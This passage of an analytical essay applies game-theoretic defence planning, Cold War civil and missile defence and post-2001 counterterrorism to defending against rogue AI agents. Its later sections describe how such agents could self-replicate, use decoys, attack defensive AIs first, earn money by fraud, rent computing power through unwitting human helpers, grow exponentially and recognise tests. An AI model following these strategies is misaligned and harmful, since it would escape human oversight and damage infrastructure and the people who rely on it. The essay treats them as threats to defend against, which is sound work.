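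min over defences [ max over attacks [ min over ways of operating (cost) ] ]

To include repairs, the modellers recalculate the operating cost as each damaged part comes back into service.

Brown and colleagues compared defences on a standard test model of an electricity grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines, and the defender could make eight invulnerable. Without any defence, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, mostly in unmet demand for electricity. The best defence reduced this to $421,028. They also tried the natural approach of protecting the four lines cut in the worst attack on the undefended grid, then choosing the other four as well as possible. This left a cost of $538,192 an hour, almost 28 per cent more than under the best defence, which protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack. A defender who has correctly identified the worst attack can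 therefore still choose a worse defence by protecting all of its targets.

The two-station example shows how much recovery can reduce losses. If other plants can take over half of the power station's work, a successful attack on it causes a loss of only 5. The best split of protection becomes 0.56 for the power station and 0.44 for the pumping station, and the expected loss falls from 2.86 to 2.22. Backing up half of the pumping station's work instead would lower the expected loss to 1.67, because the defender could then move protection from the pumping station to the power station. Spare capacity is sometimes more useful at the less valuable target, where it may also be cheaper.

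For some systems, a defence can limit the damage from any number of attacks. Brown and colleagues studied part of America's emergency oil reserve, which pumps oil from two storage sites in Louisiana to refineries and ports. Without defences, attackers could stop the flow entirely by destroying both sites. If the government secured everything within ten miles of each site, three-quarters of the capacity would survive however many other parts the attackers destroyed. This guarantee is useful when nobody knows the attacker's strength, but it assumes that nothing can get through the secured zones.

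### Random patrols at airports and ports

Security forces have used Stackelberg games to plan real patrols. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomises the times and places of road checkpoints and dog patrols, giving more weight to important targets (Pita and Jain, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). The police can override its schedule. The checkpoints cover the airport's six inbound roads, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

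The US Coast Guard began using a related program for its boat patrols in Boston in April 2011, as An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT*. Earlier programs had assumed a perfectly rational attacker. PROTECT instead allows for mistakes, using a formula from behavioural economics for the probability that the attacker chooses target i:

P(i) = e^(λUᵢ) / Σ e^(λUⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from target i, and the sum runs over all targets. The attacker chooses at random if λ is 0 and almost always picks the best target when λ is large. With an even split between the two stations, the expected gains are 5 and 2, so an attacker with λ = 0.5 would choose the power station 82 per cent of the time. For Boston, An and colleagues consulted the Coast Guard's experts on terrorist behaviour, settled on a range for λ of 0.5 to 4 and planned for 1.5. In simulations, planning for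 1.5 worked better across the range than planning for a perfectly rational attacker, and its advantage grew when crews did not always carry out the planned patrols.

The Coast Guard also compared real patrols before and after the change. Before it, boats had gone out much more on some days of the week than on others and had visited the most valuable targets irregularly. Both patterns disappeared. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a better deterrent. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before, although the Coast Guard had not added boats.

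This is good evidence that the patrols became less predictable, but weak evidence that they prevented attacks. There was no comparison port, and the crews received better guidance at the same time. The increase in reports of illicit activity suggests that the crews were watching more closely, but it doesn't show that fewer people were planning attacks.

Random patrols also depend on keeping each day's schedule secret, and the schedule is stored on a computer. If an AI agent could read the guard's schedule in the two-station example, it would strike whichever station was unguarded. The expected loss would be 0.71 × 4 + 0.29 × 10 ≈ 5.7, which is worse than the loss of 4 if the guard always stood at the power station.

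### How rogue AI agents strain the models

Most of these models assume that the attacker can strike only once or a few times. This is reasonable for a terrorist cell, which an attack may expose or use up, but software can attack many places at once. If an attacker can hit both stations, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − x) + 4 × x, which is lowest, at 4, when the power station gets the whole unit. Spare capacity for the power station would not reduce this loss, because the station is already fully protected, but backing up half of the pumping station's work would reduce it to 2.

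Whether it is worth hardening many similar targets depends on how many of them the attacker will strike. Bier concludes that defending a large number of similar targets is hopeless, because each one is so unlikely to be attacked. Suppose that an attacker will choose one of 1,000 waterworks and cause £4 million of damage. The expected loss at each is £4,000, so giving every waterworks a £10,000 lock would be wasteful. But if a rogue agent attacks all 1,000, each lock that works prevents £4 million of damage. The locks also no longer divert the attack to another waterworks, because all of them are already under attack. Hardening many small targets therefore makes more sense against an agent that can copy itself than against a terrorist cell, even though the agent may do much more damage in total.

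An agent can also try the same target repeatedly. If a power station stops 71 per cent of attacks, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of three independent attempts will succeed. Against such an attacker, a defence that fails at random is much weaker than one that works every time or locks the attacker out after the first failed attempt.

The models also assume that the attacker has a fixed budget. Brown and colleagues suggest a cautious upper limit for terrorists, such as simultaneous attacks on ten electricity substations in one region. No comparable limit is obvious for software. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) models a defender who knows only the probability of each level of attacker resources. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* has both sides spread limited resources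 over several targets. The attacker puts fewer resources into the targets the defender values most, because they are harder to attack successfully. These models are more realistic for AI agents than models of a single strike, but they do not cover an agent that uses what it gains from each successful attack to carry out the next.

Another assumption is that the defender can list all the targets. Brown and colleagues found that public sources often contain everything an attacker needs to plan a devastating attack on infrastructure. An AI agent could read far more of these sources than a human team, so it might find a target the defender missed. If a third target worth 8 is unprotected, the attacker will attack it, and the split between the two stations will make no difference.

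In these models, an attacker is deterred when an attack costs more than its expected gain. If an attack on either station costs the attacker 3, the best split deters it, because the expected gain is only 2.86. If an attack costs 0.1, the defender cannot deter it with one unit of protection. Attempts by an AI agent may take only a little computing time. Bier suggests using better intelligence to raise the attacker's costs when there are too many targets to harden. Against a rogue agent, that could mean making stolen computing power harder to get and use. Planners would also struggle to choose a value of λ for an AI agent, because nobody has the kind of experience with rogue agents that the Coast Guard's advisers had with terrorists.

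Li and Zhu apply game theory to AI attackers, treating a cyber conflict as a repeated game in which AI agents on both sides learn. They argue that AI often increases the attacker's existing advantage. Attackers need to succeed only once and can try many methods in parallel, while defenders must avoid false alarms and keep services running. Li and Zhu therefore define winning as limiting the damage and recovering quickly, and they want defenders to calculate how much to spend on prevention and on recovery. Their argument for the attacker's advantage is plausible but qualitative, so it does not show how large that advantage is.

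Copying also weakens the case for interdiction. Stopping a single attacker protects every target at once, which is why interdiction did so well in the example with 101 targets. But if an agent has made ten copies of itself, and defenders have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each one before it strikes, they have only an 11 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

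## Civil defence and missile defence in the Cold War

For about 40 years, American and Soviet planners tried to limit the damage from an opponent that could respond to each new defence. Shelters and evacuation are forms of resilience. Shooting down a missile or destroying it before launch is interdiction, because it acts on the attack itself. The Pentagon compared the costs of these measures in the 1960s, and its figures help to explain why it relied mainly on the threat of retaliation instead.

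### Shelters and evacuation

In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million, mainly to find, mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings. Fallout is the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion near the ground throws into the air. Thick walls block most of its radiation, which weakens greatly within two weeks, so people can survive in a basement with food and water. Congress agreed but refused most of the nearly $700 million he requested the next year, and spending soon fell to roughly $100 million a year.

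On paper, a much larger programme looked inexpensive for the number of lives it would save. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a declassified study by the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated how many of 210 million Americans would survive if 400 Soviet missiles hit cities in 1970 while others hit military targets. The last column below shows each increase in cost divided by the number of extra survivors.

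| Shelter programme | Total cost | Population surviving | Cost per extra survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | – |
| 70 million fallout spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | about $4 |
| 230 million fallout spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | about $200 |
| Fallout spaces, plus blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | about $800 |
| Fallout spaces, plus blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas | $22.4 billion | 60% | about $1,500 |

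These estimates assumed that 90 per cent of people would reach the best shelter available. A follow-up, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), estimated that about 10 per cent more of the population would die if only half the blast-shelter spaces were occupied. Shelters also did not protect industry. With the full fallout programme, 52 per cent of people would survive the 400 missiles, but only 37 per cent of manufacturing capacity would. Congress never paid for the full programme.

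Evacuation seemed cheaper than building shelters, and from the mid-1970s officials drew up plans for "crisis relocation", which would move roughly 150 million people from cities and areas near military bases to small towns before an attack. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion programme, which officials claimed could raise the survival rate in a major attack from about 40 to 80 per cent. They assumed that there would be several days' warning, that roads would be clear, that host towns could feed the newcomers, and that the Soviet Union would not wait to attack until people had to go home. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that the available damage estimates did not account for whether people could stay sheltered or evacuated through a long crisis. Congress withheld most of the money, many local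 governments refused to take part, and officials dropped the plan in the mid-1980s.

Switzerland and Finland went much further with shelters by making them part of ordinary construction. Since the 1960s Swiss law has required owners of new homes to build a shelter or contribute to a public one, and the country now has about 9 million spaces, roughly one per resident. Finland has about 4.8 million spaces for 5.6 million people. Many Finnish shelters serve as car parks or sports halls, which owners must be able to convert within 72 hours. People can reach these shelters without leaving town, and the cost is spread over decades of building. But the shelters still need testing. When Swiss authorities tested a tunnel shelter for 20,000 people in Lucerne in 1987, one of its blast doors would not close properly. Neither country had nuclear weapons or was a main target, so an attacker had little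 reason to add warheads to overcome their shelters.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The Soviet Union did have a reason to add warheads. If the United States protected more of its people, Soviet leaders could restore the threat by building more missiles. The cost-exchange ratio measures who would win such a race:

cost-exchange ratio = cost of offsetting one more missile / cost of one more missile

When the ratio is above 1, the attacker can cancel the defender's gains for less than the defender spent on them. *Damage Limiting* estimated the cost of a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. Its figures for fallout shelters combined with defences around cities against missiles and bombers give the following ratios.

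| Population kept alive | Cost of offsetting one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | $80 million | 3.2 |
| 69% | $140 million | 5.6 |
| 75% | $260 million | 10.4 |
| 82% | $500 million | 20 |

The ratio rises because an attacker can hit undefended towns before turning to defended cities, which are harder to attack. To save more people, the defender has to protect smaller and smaller places, and each needs $400 million of radar and related equipment.

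Destroying missiles before launch looked far cheaper. If the United States could also hit Soviet launch sites, the ratio at 75 per cent survival fell to about 0.9. But that figure assumed three missiles at each site, and with only one at each, the ratio rose to 3. American missiles also could not destroy submarines at sea or launchers whose locations were unknown. When the number of Soviet missiles out of reach rose from 100 to 250, the cost of saving 70 per cent of American industry rose from $22 billion to $49 billion.

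*A Summary Study* gave a more optimistic estimate, that 70 to 75 per cent of Americans would survive if the two sides spent equally. This scenario assumed, however, that American missiles had already struck the Soviet launch sites and that only about 22 per cent of the Soviet land-based missile force was left to fire at cities. If the Soviet Union fired at cities first, it could use about 4.5 times as much of that force.

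*Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008), the memoir of the Air Force general who led this work, reports its main conclusion that an attacker could overwhelm any investment in limiting damage by enlarging the attack, while spending less than the defender. The figures are less one-sided than this conclusion suggests, since some of the ratios are close to 1, but the favourable ratios depend on finding the missiles and hitting them before launch.

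### Decoys, warheads and attacks on the defence

An attacker could sometimes counter a missile defence by putting more warheads and decoys on each missile instead of building more missiles. Nike-X, the American missile defence then in development, would have cost about $2 million for every object it shot down, on top of a fixed cost of $2.4 billion. *A Summary Study* assumed that a Soviet missile aimed at a defended city would carry five small warheads and 22 decoys that the defence could not distinguish from them. Shooting down all 27 objects would cost $54 million, while the missile would cost about $22 million by the study's formula. The defence would still have reduced the explosive power the missile carried, because the same missile could carry a single warhead with ten times the power of the five combined to an undefended city.

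American planners trusted real warheads more than decoys. They calculated that adding five light warheads to their force would cost about $7 million, and that the Soviet Union would have to spend $10 million to stop them. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with three warheads, each aimed at a different target.

Kent gives an example of how much a defence depends on telling objects apart. Suppose that 1,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets of unequal value, and the defender has 200 interceptors that each work 70 per cent of the time. If the defender cannot tell where each warhead is going, the interceptors destroy 140 warheads and save 14 per cent of the targets' total value. If the attacker replaces 20 warheads with 400 decoys, the share saved falls to 11 per cent. But if there are no decoys and radar shows which warheads are heading for the most valuable targets, the same interceptors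 save almost a third of the value.

The attacker can also strike the defence first. In the 1960s American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was building 40 missile-defence sites around Tallinn, in Estonia. Kent assumed that each had 15 interceptors with an 80 per cent chance of success. If the United States aimed 1,000 warheads at other targets and none at the sites, 520 would get through. If it first used 160 of them against the sites, 696 of the remaining 840 would get through. The American war plan assigned 200 warheads to attacking the sites. They turned out to be for shooting down aircraft, so suspicion of a missile defence had been enough to make the United States plan an attack on it.

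### When protection looks like a threat

Late in 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* advised against trying to protect American cities from a heavy Soviet attack. McNamara argued that the Soviet Union needed to be able to retaliate, just as the United States did, so it would have to expand its forces in response and Americans would be no better off. He held that their security rested on deterrence, which required that enough weapons survive a surprise attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return.

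Protection may also make war more likely. A shield that could not stop 1,000 missiles might stop the 50 that survived a surprise attack, so it is most useful to a country that strikes first. An opponent who sees the shield being built may fear such a strike and, in a crisis, fire before it loses its missiles. Evacuating cities could cause the same alarm, since a government might do so before launching its own missiles. Americans felt some of this alarm too. The opening statement at a 1976 U.S. congressional hearing mentioned growing rumours of a "civil defense gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

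Supporters of defence replied that a government has a duty to protect its people, and that shelters and interceptors cannot destroy cities. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, took this view in 1967. America's Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, which they thought might save 30 to 50 million lives and would make a Soviet attack riskier to plan. McNamara himself accepted that a limited system costing about $4 billion could protect the country against accidental launches and a small Chinese attack.

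The stability argument is strong against a missile shield owned by a country that could also destroy most of its opponent's missiles. It is much weaker against shelters alone, such as Switzerland's, which gave nobody a reason to fear a Swiss first strike.

### The 1972 treaty and Nitze's criteria

In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The United States opened its only site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down the next year. The treaty did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides kept adding them.

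President Ronald Reagan revived the idea of a national shield in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative. Two years later Paul Nitze, his arms-control adviser, set out two conditions that any system would have to meet besides working. It had to be survivable, because a defence the enemy could easily destroy would invite an attack. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defence had to cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it (a cost-exchange ratio below 1). The programme never produced a system that met both conditions, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

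### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, and in May he put its cost at $175 billion. A year later the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching his order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). About 60 per cent of this would pay for 7,800 armed satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched almost at once. The system needs so many because a satellite has only three to five minutes to reach a missile while the missile's engines are firing, and most satellites are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. They also have to fly so low that air resistance limits their life to about five years.

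A defence that needs 7,800 satellites to counter ten missiles would need about 780 more satellites for each extra missile. At the CBO's assumed $22 million per satellite, those would cost about $17 billion before any replacements. Even if the extra missile cost the attacker $200 million, the defender would have to spend about 86 times as much to counter it.

*Cost estimate for 'Golden Dome' missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports the CBO's conclusion that its system could engage every missile from a regional adversary such as North Korea, but that Russia or China could overwhelm it. The CBO also cautioned that engaging a missile does not guarantee destroying it. The current US defence against intercontinental missiles has 44 interceptors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026).

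General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion and says that the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the government has published few details of the design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the space-based interceptors. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that Guetlein has told legislators these interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. The space-based layer would fail Nitze's cost test even if the CBO had overstated its price tenfold. A system meant only for a few North Korean missiles could still be worth having if North Korea could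 not afford to build many more.

### What carries over to rogue AI agents

The cost-exchange ratio is also useful for assessing defences against rogue AI agents, but for software patches the unit is a method of attack rather than a single weapon. An interceptor destroys at most one object, and the attacker can send another, whereas a patch blocks the same method any number of times. The relevant comparison is therefore between the cost of finding a new method and the cost of closing it off everywhere. Hunting down individual copies of an agent is more like missile defence. If a new copy costs a few dollars of computing and removing it takes hours of skilled work, the ratio heavily favours the attacker, and an agent could make it worse by launching harmless programs as decoys. An AI defender would also have to pass Nitze's test of survivability, because a capable agent might attack it first,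 as American planners intended to do with the defences at Tallinn.

Deterrence carries over much less well, because a rogue agent may have no territory or population to threaten and no government that could sign a treaty on its behalf. The superpowers could leave their cities largely undefended because each expected the other to fear retaliation, so the absence of a nuclear attack is poor evidence that shelters or interceptors would have worked. A society that could not deter a rogue agent with the threat of retaliation would have to rely on defences that were never tested in an actual attack during the Cold War.

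The stability argument still applies between countries. Spare transformers and offline backups threaten nobody, but an AI that can enter foreign computers to hunt rogue agents could also sabotage those computers. A rival government would struggle to tell whether the AI was meant for defence or sabotage, and might build a similar system in response.

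## Hardening targets or striking first after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the United States could not deter the group behind them as it had deterred the Soviet Union. The American government responded in two ways. At home, it hardened targets. Federal staff took over screening airline passengers, airlines had to fit reinforced cockpit doors, thousands of air marshals flew undercover, and border officers began taking visitors' fingerprints. The new Department of Homeland Security also tried to list the infrastructure that needed protection. By 2006 the list had about 77,000 entries, including a petting zoo, and Indiana had more entries than any other state.

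Abroad, the government set out to stop enemies before they attacked. President George W. Bush sent a new National Security Strategy to Congress on 20 September 2002, and PBS (2002) reported that it would support possible military action against Iraq. The strategy's chapter on weapons of mass destruction, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, argues that the threat of retaliation will not deter terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no state to lose. It concludes, "We cannot let our enemies strike first." The chapter also calls for preparations to limit the effects of such weapons, partly because enemies who expect little effect may not use them.

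### Preemption, prevention and policing

O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, explain that international law has long accepted preemption, the use of force against an attack that is about to happen. They add that the Bush administration broadened the word to also cover preventive war, the use of force against an enemy that might attack one day.

Lawyers had often looked for visible signs of an imminent attack, such as an army massing at a border. The White House wanted to adapt this test to enemies who hide their weapons, and claimed the right to act even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain. It had a point, since the hijackers of 2001 gave no such sign. But the test rules out very little if a government does not need to know when or where an attack will come. Keller and Mitchell (2020) found the text so ambiguous that it was hard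 to tell whether the administration had made a radical change or restated an old option.

Policing is a third way to act against attackers. Police arrest particular suspects, sometimes for plotting an attack that has not happened, and prosecutors then have to convince a court. Intelligence agencies find out who is planning what, and the other three approaches depend on that information. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008) gives several examples of European states that defeated terrorist groups at home, such as West Germany, which captured the leaders of the Baader-Meinhof Group. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND studied 268 terrorist groups that ended between 1968 and 2006 without splintering, and concluded that policing and intelligence work had ended 40 per cent of them and military force only 7 per cent. However, police can do little about a group that a foreign government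 protects, as the Taliban protected al-Qaida in Afghanistan.

### Attackers who switch targets

The best-known evidence that terrorists respond to hardening comes from airport metal detectors, which the United States introduced in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to predict the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds. They then added a variable that changed when a policy began, to see whether attacks departed from the earlier pattern.

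Enders and Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) add that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so the switch may have made matters worse for the victims. They also report that stronger security at American embassies led to fewer attacks there but more attacks on diplomats elsewhere, and that after rich countries tightened security in 2001, terrorism shifted to poorer ones.

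The detectors may not have caused all of these changes. In February 1973 Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back, and the effect of that agreement is hard to separate from that of the detectors in quarterly figures. Some of the rise in kidnapping was probably unrelated to airport security. Guerrillas in Argentina, for example, were then seizing foreign executives for ransom.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, partly addressed this problem by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found a mixture of displacement, in which attacks move elsewhere, and "diffusion of benefits", in which attacks also decline at unhardened targets. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure. It reported that detectors reduce hijackings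 but described displacement only as a possibility. Defenders should therefore expect some attackers to switch targets, but not assume that every prevented attack will happen elsewhere.

Hijackers also learned to get past the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a new wave of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, in which some hijackers used plastic guns and others threatened to ignite bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. Many of those with bottles wanted to reach Cuba, and a kidnapping would not have got them there.

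### Too much hardening and too few strikes

One country's defences can harm another by displacing attacks onto it, while a successful strike on a common enemy helps every country the enemy might have attacked. Sandler (2003) uses a simple game in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* to show how these side effects distort governments' choices.

Two countries face the same terrorists. A country that hardens its targets gains 6, but each country then loses 4. Its own loss comes from paying for the defences and from attacks on its citizens abroad, while the other country's loss comes from attacks diverted there. A country that strikes the terrorists loses 6, but each country gains 4.

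| Who acts | Hardening | Striking the terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 each | 0 each |
| One country | 2 for the country that acts, −4 for the other | −2 for the country that acts, 4 for the other |
| Both countries | −2 each | 2 each |

Each country does better by hardening, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the other does nothing, and −2 instead of −4 if the other also hardens. Both therefore harden and get −2, although both would have got 0 by doing nothing. With strikes, each country does better by waiting. It gets 0 instead of −2 if the other waits, and 4 instead of 2 if the other strikes. Neither therefore strikes, although both would get 2 if both did.

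Sandler and Siqueira show that if the two countries can each choose between hardening, striking and doing nothing, both will harden, which has the lowest combined payoff of the nine possible outcomes. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, reach the same conclusion when countries can also harden and strike at once.

A country that terrorists attack more than others may still strike alone. In one version of the game in Sandler and Arce's *Terrorism & game theory* (2003), the United States gains 8 from its own strike instead of 4, which leaves it with a net gain of 2. The European Union gains 4 without doing anything. Sandler and Arce think this may describe the American position after 2001.

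Sharing intelligence can even make over-hardening worse, unless governments also agree on how much to harden. Governments that know which country the terrorists prefer to attack can work harder to divert the attack.

According to Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global Terrorism*, countries harden targets too much if attacks harm only people and property at home, but too little if the threat is global, because each ignores the protection it gives to foreigners. Sandler's example is Greece, where the 17 November group often attacked American and other foreign targets. The group carried out 146 attacks and murdered 22 people before police made their first arrests in 2002, after an accidental explosion.

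All these payoffs are assumptions rather than measurements. They show how governments could go wrong, but not how much any government overspent. The conclusion about strikes also assumes that a strike hits the right enemy and weakens it.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, compared the cost-effectiveness of reinforced cockpit doors, which harden the target, with that of armed air marshals, who act against the attacker. According to an extract quoted in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), they estimated that the doors reduced the risk by 16.67 per cent for $40 million a year, and the marshals by 1.67 per cent for $900 million. The marshals' figure is low mainly because Stewart and Mueller assumed that marshals were on only about one flight in ten.

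The cost of saving a life is

cost per life = yearly cost / (expected deaths per year × reduction in risk)

If 300 deaths a year are expected, equivalent to one attack on the scale of September 11 every decade, hardened cockpit doors save 50 lives a year and air marshals save five. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of US Aviation Security* puts the cost per life saved at $800,000 for the doors and $180 million for the marshals. American regulators normally aim to spend between $1 million and $10 million to save a life.

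The reductions in risk are judgements, since nobody can observe how many hijackings a door prevented. Modest errors in them would not matter, because the marshals would have to reduce the risk by 30 per cent, 18 times the estimate, to achieve a cost of $10 million per life saved.

The original calculation also ignored damage to property and business, which was enormous in 2001. *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) used a broader measure of losses and treated each defence as one of many layers.

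The objection that attackers react is harder to answer. The doors would save fewer than 50 lives a year if they led terrorists to bomb trains instead. Marshals might do better than the estimate, because an attacker who does not know which flights carry them may avoid all flights. The calculation also missed a danger that the doors create. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the door as it was designed to work, locking the captain out of the cockpit, and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

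Even with these corrections, the doors seem worth the money. They are cheap, they work without anyone having to identify the hijacker, and once every airliner has one, hijackers have no unprotected airliner to choose instead. Few other targets are so easy to protect. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Full Body Scanners*, note that typical protection for buildings and bridges is worth its cost only if an attack is very likely.

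Governments may have political reasons to buy such protection anyway. Sandler and Siqueira describe a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita in which voters reward governments for visible defences but not for general work against terrorists, much of which is secret. In the model, governments therefore spend too much on the visible defences.

### The costs of striking first

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction. The invasion was preventive rather than preemptive, because there was no sign of an imminent Iraqi attack. American inspectors later found no usable stockpiles. Nearly 4,500 American troops had died in the war by the end of 2011, and the Iraq Body Count project recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence.

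The war also helped terrorists to recruit. In 2006 American intelligence agencies judged that it had become a "cause celebre" for jihadists. A group that grew during the fighting joined al-Qaida in 2004 and later became Islamic State. A government that counted only the cost of the invasion would have missed much of the harm.

Backlash can be temporary. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that terrorist attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months after American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986 in response to an attack on a Berlin nightclub. Britain became a target because some of the aircraft had flown from its bases. Attacks returned to their earlier average within about a year. Not all strikes are mistaken, either. Sandler attributed a small fall in international terrorism after 2001 to the disruption of al-Qaida in Afghanistan.

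The possibility of error changes the result of the game. Suppose that each country gains 4 from a strike on the right target, as before, but loses 4 from a strike on the wrong one, which creates new enemies. If the intelligence is right half the time, a strike brings no benefit on average, and two countries that both strike lose 6 each. Joint strikes are better than doing nothing only if the intelligence is right more than 87.5 per cent of the time. So governments may carry out too few accurate strikes and still be wise to avoid most of the strikes they consider.

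### Pushing a rogue agent onto weaker countries

Hardening could also divert rogue AI agents. If one country secures its banks and data centres and its neighbour does not, an agent that fails in the secured country may move to the neighbour, where it could steal money and computing power and return stronger. In the table, a country that hardens alone gains 2. If the agent's growth in the neighbouring country later reduces that country's payoff by more than 2, it would have been better off if neither had hardened.

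Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help poorer ones with their defences, and they could start with the organisations that many others depend on. Sandler and Siqueira describe a similar proposal for airlines by Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther. Airlines do not usually rescreen luggage from connecting flights, so public money does the most good at the airlines that transfer the most passengers to other airlines. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are probably large cloud companies and the suppliers of widely used software.

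Software also reverses part of Sandler's result. A patch to an open-source program can protect its users in every country, so those who could pay for it are likely to spend too little, as with strikes on a common enemy. The backlog facing open-source maintainers suggests that they are spending too little.

Terrorists differ from rogue agents in ways that limit the comparison. A terrorist group has few members, but an agent that can copy itself could attack the hardened country and its neighbour at the same time. Hijackers took about five years to find reliable ways past metal detectors, while the model that Unit 42 observed looked for a new target within a single session. Governments that needed years of quarterly figures to notice displacement would react far too slowly.

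Police cannot arrest an agent, and seizing a server removes only the copies on it. But investigators can read a captured copy's files and run it repeatedly in isolation, which may reveal more than a suspect would. Deleting a copy, unlike killing a person, also leaves no angry relatives whom the other side could recruit, although breaking into foreign servers to do it could anger the owners and their government.

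The distinction between preemption and prevention also applies to rogue AI agents. Cutting off an agent that is already probing a power grid's controls is preemption, and defenders can check the evidence in the network's records. Disabling a foreign laboratory's data centre because its next model might escape is prevention. Like the invasion of Iraq, it would depend on a judgement about a danger that had not yet appeared. Tests are a poor basis for that judgement when models can recognise them.

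Hunting agents across borders would also leave one country with most of the cost and diplomatic risk. A country that the agents attack often and that has the most capable AI would be the most likely to take this on, much as the United States did after 2001. The other countries would get its protection without paying for it, but they would also suffer from its mistakes.

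## Why absorbing attacks does not stop an attacker from growing

If every country waits for another to hunt rogue agents, the agents stay at large. The argument for resilience still holds in that case, but only if its fourth premise is true, that an attacker left at large does not outgrow the design basis. Whether it is true depends on what an agent gains from its attacks, which may have little to do with what its victims lose.

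Suppose an agent steals £100,000 from a bank's customers and the bank's insurer repays them. The agent still has £100,000 to spend on its next attack. Offline backups do more to limit the agent's gains, because a hospital that can restore its records has less reason to pay a ransom. But backups do not take back the passwords the agent copied or the computing time it used while it was inside the hospital's machines. A patch that makes the attack fail denies the agent all of these gains. Hardening systems in this way can therefore slow an attacker's growth, while measures that only help victims recover may not.

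### What a rogue agent could accumulate

Money is the most versatile gain, since an agent can exchange it for most of the others. An agent could steal money, obtain it by fraud or earn it through online work for clients who do not know they have hired an AI. In a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, METR found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying on a large scale. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the existing market in fraud using fake business emails. The estimate assumes they could compete with experienced criminals and keep the proceeds, which no agent is known to have done.

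An agent also needs computing power, which it could hijack or rent. Suppliers may ask who the customer is, but human helpers could sign contracts or open accounts for a fee, and some might never learn that an AI was paying them. More computing power lets the agent run more copies, which can earn money to pay for still more. The agent's resources may therefore grow by a percentage each month rather than by a fixed amount.

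Some agents could copy only their instructions and notes, and use a commercial model over the internet. Such an agent can spread more easily because it doesn't have to copy a model, but the company that runs the model can cut it off.

An agent's skill can grow too, as its copies share what they learn. It could also switch to a better model that somebody else has published, so defences can fall behind an agent even if it has gained no money.

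### Fifteen per cent a month

If an agent's stock of resources grows by a share g each month, it reaches ten times its starting size after

months = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

At 15 per cent a month, the stock doubles in about 5 months and grows tenfold in about 16. Defences designed to withstand an attacker ten times as strong as today's would therefore hold for about 16 months. Nobody has measured how fast a rogue agent would grow, so these figures are only illustrative.

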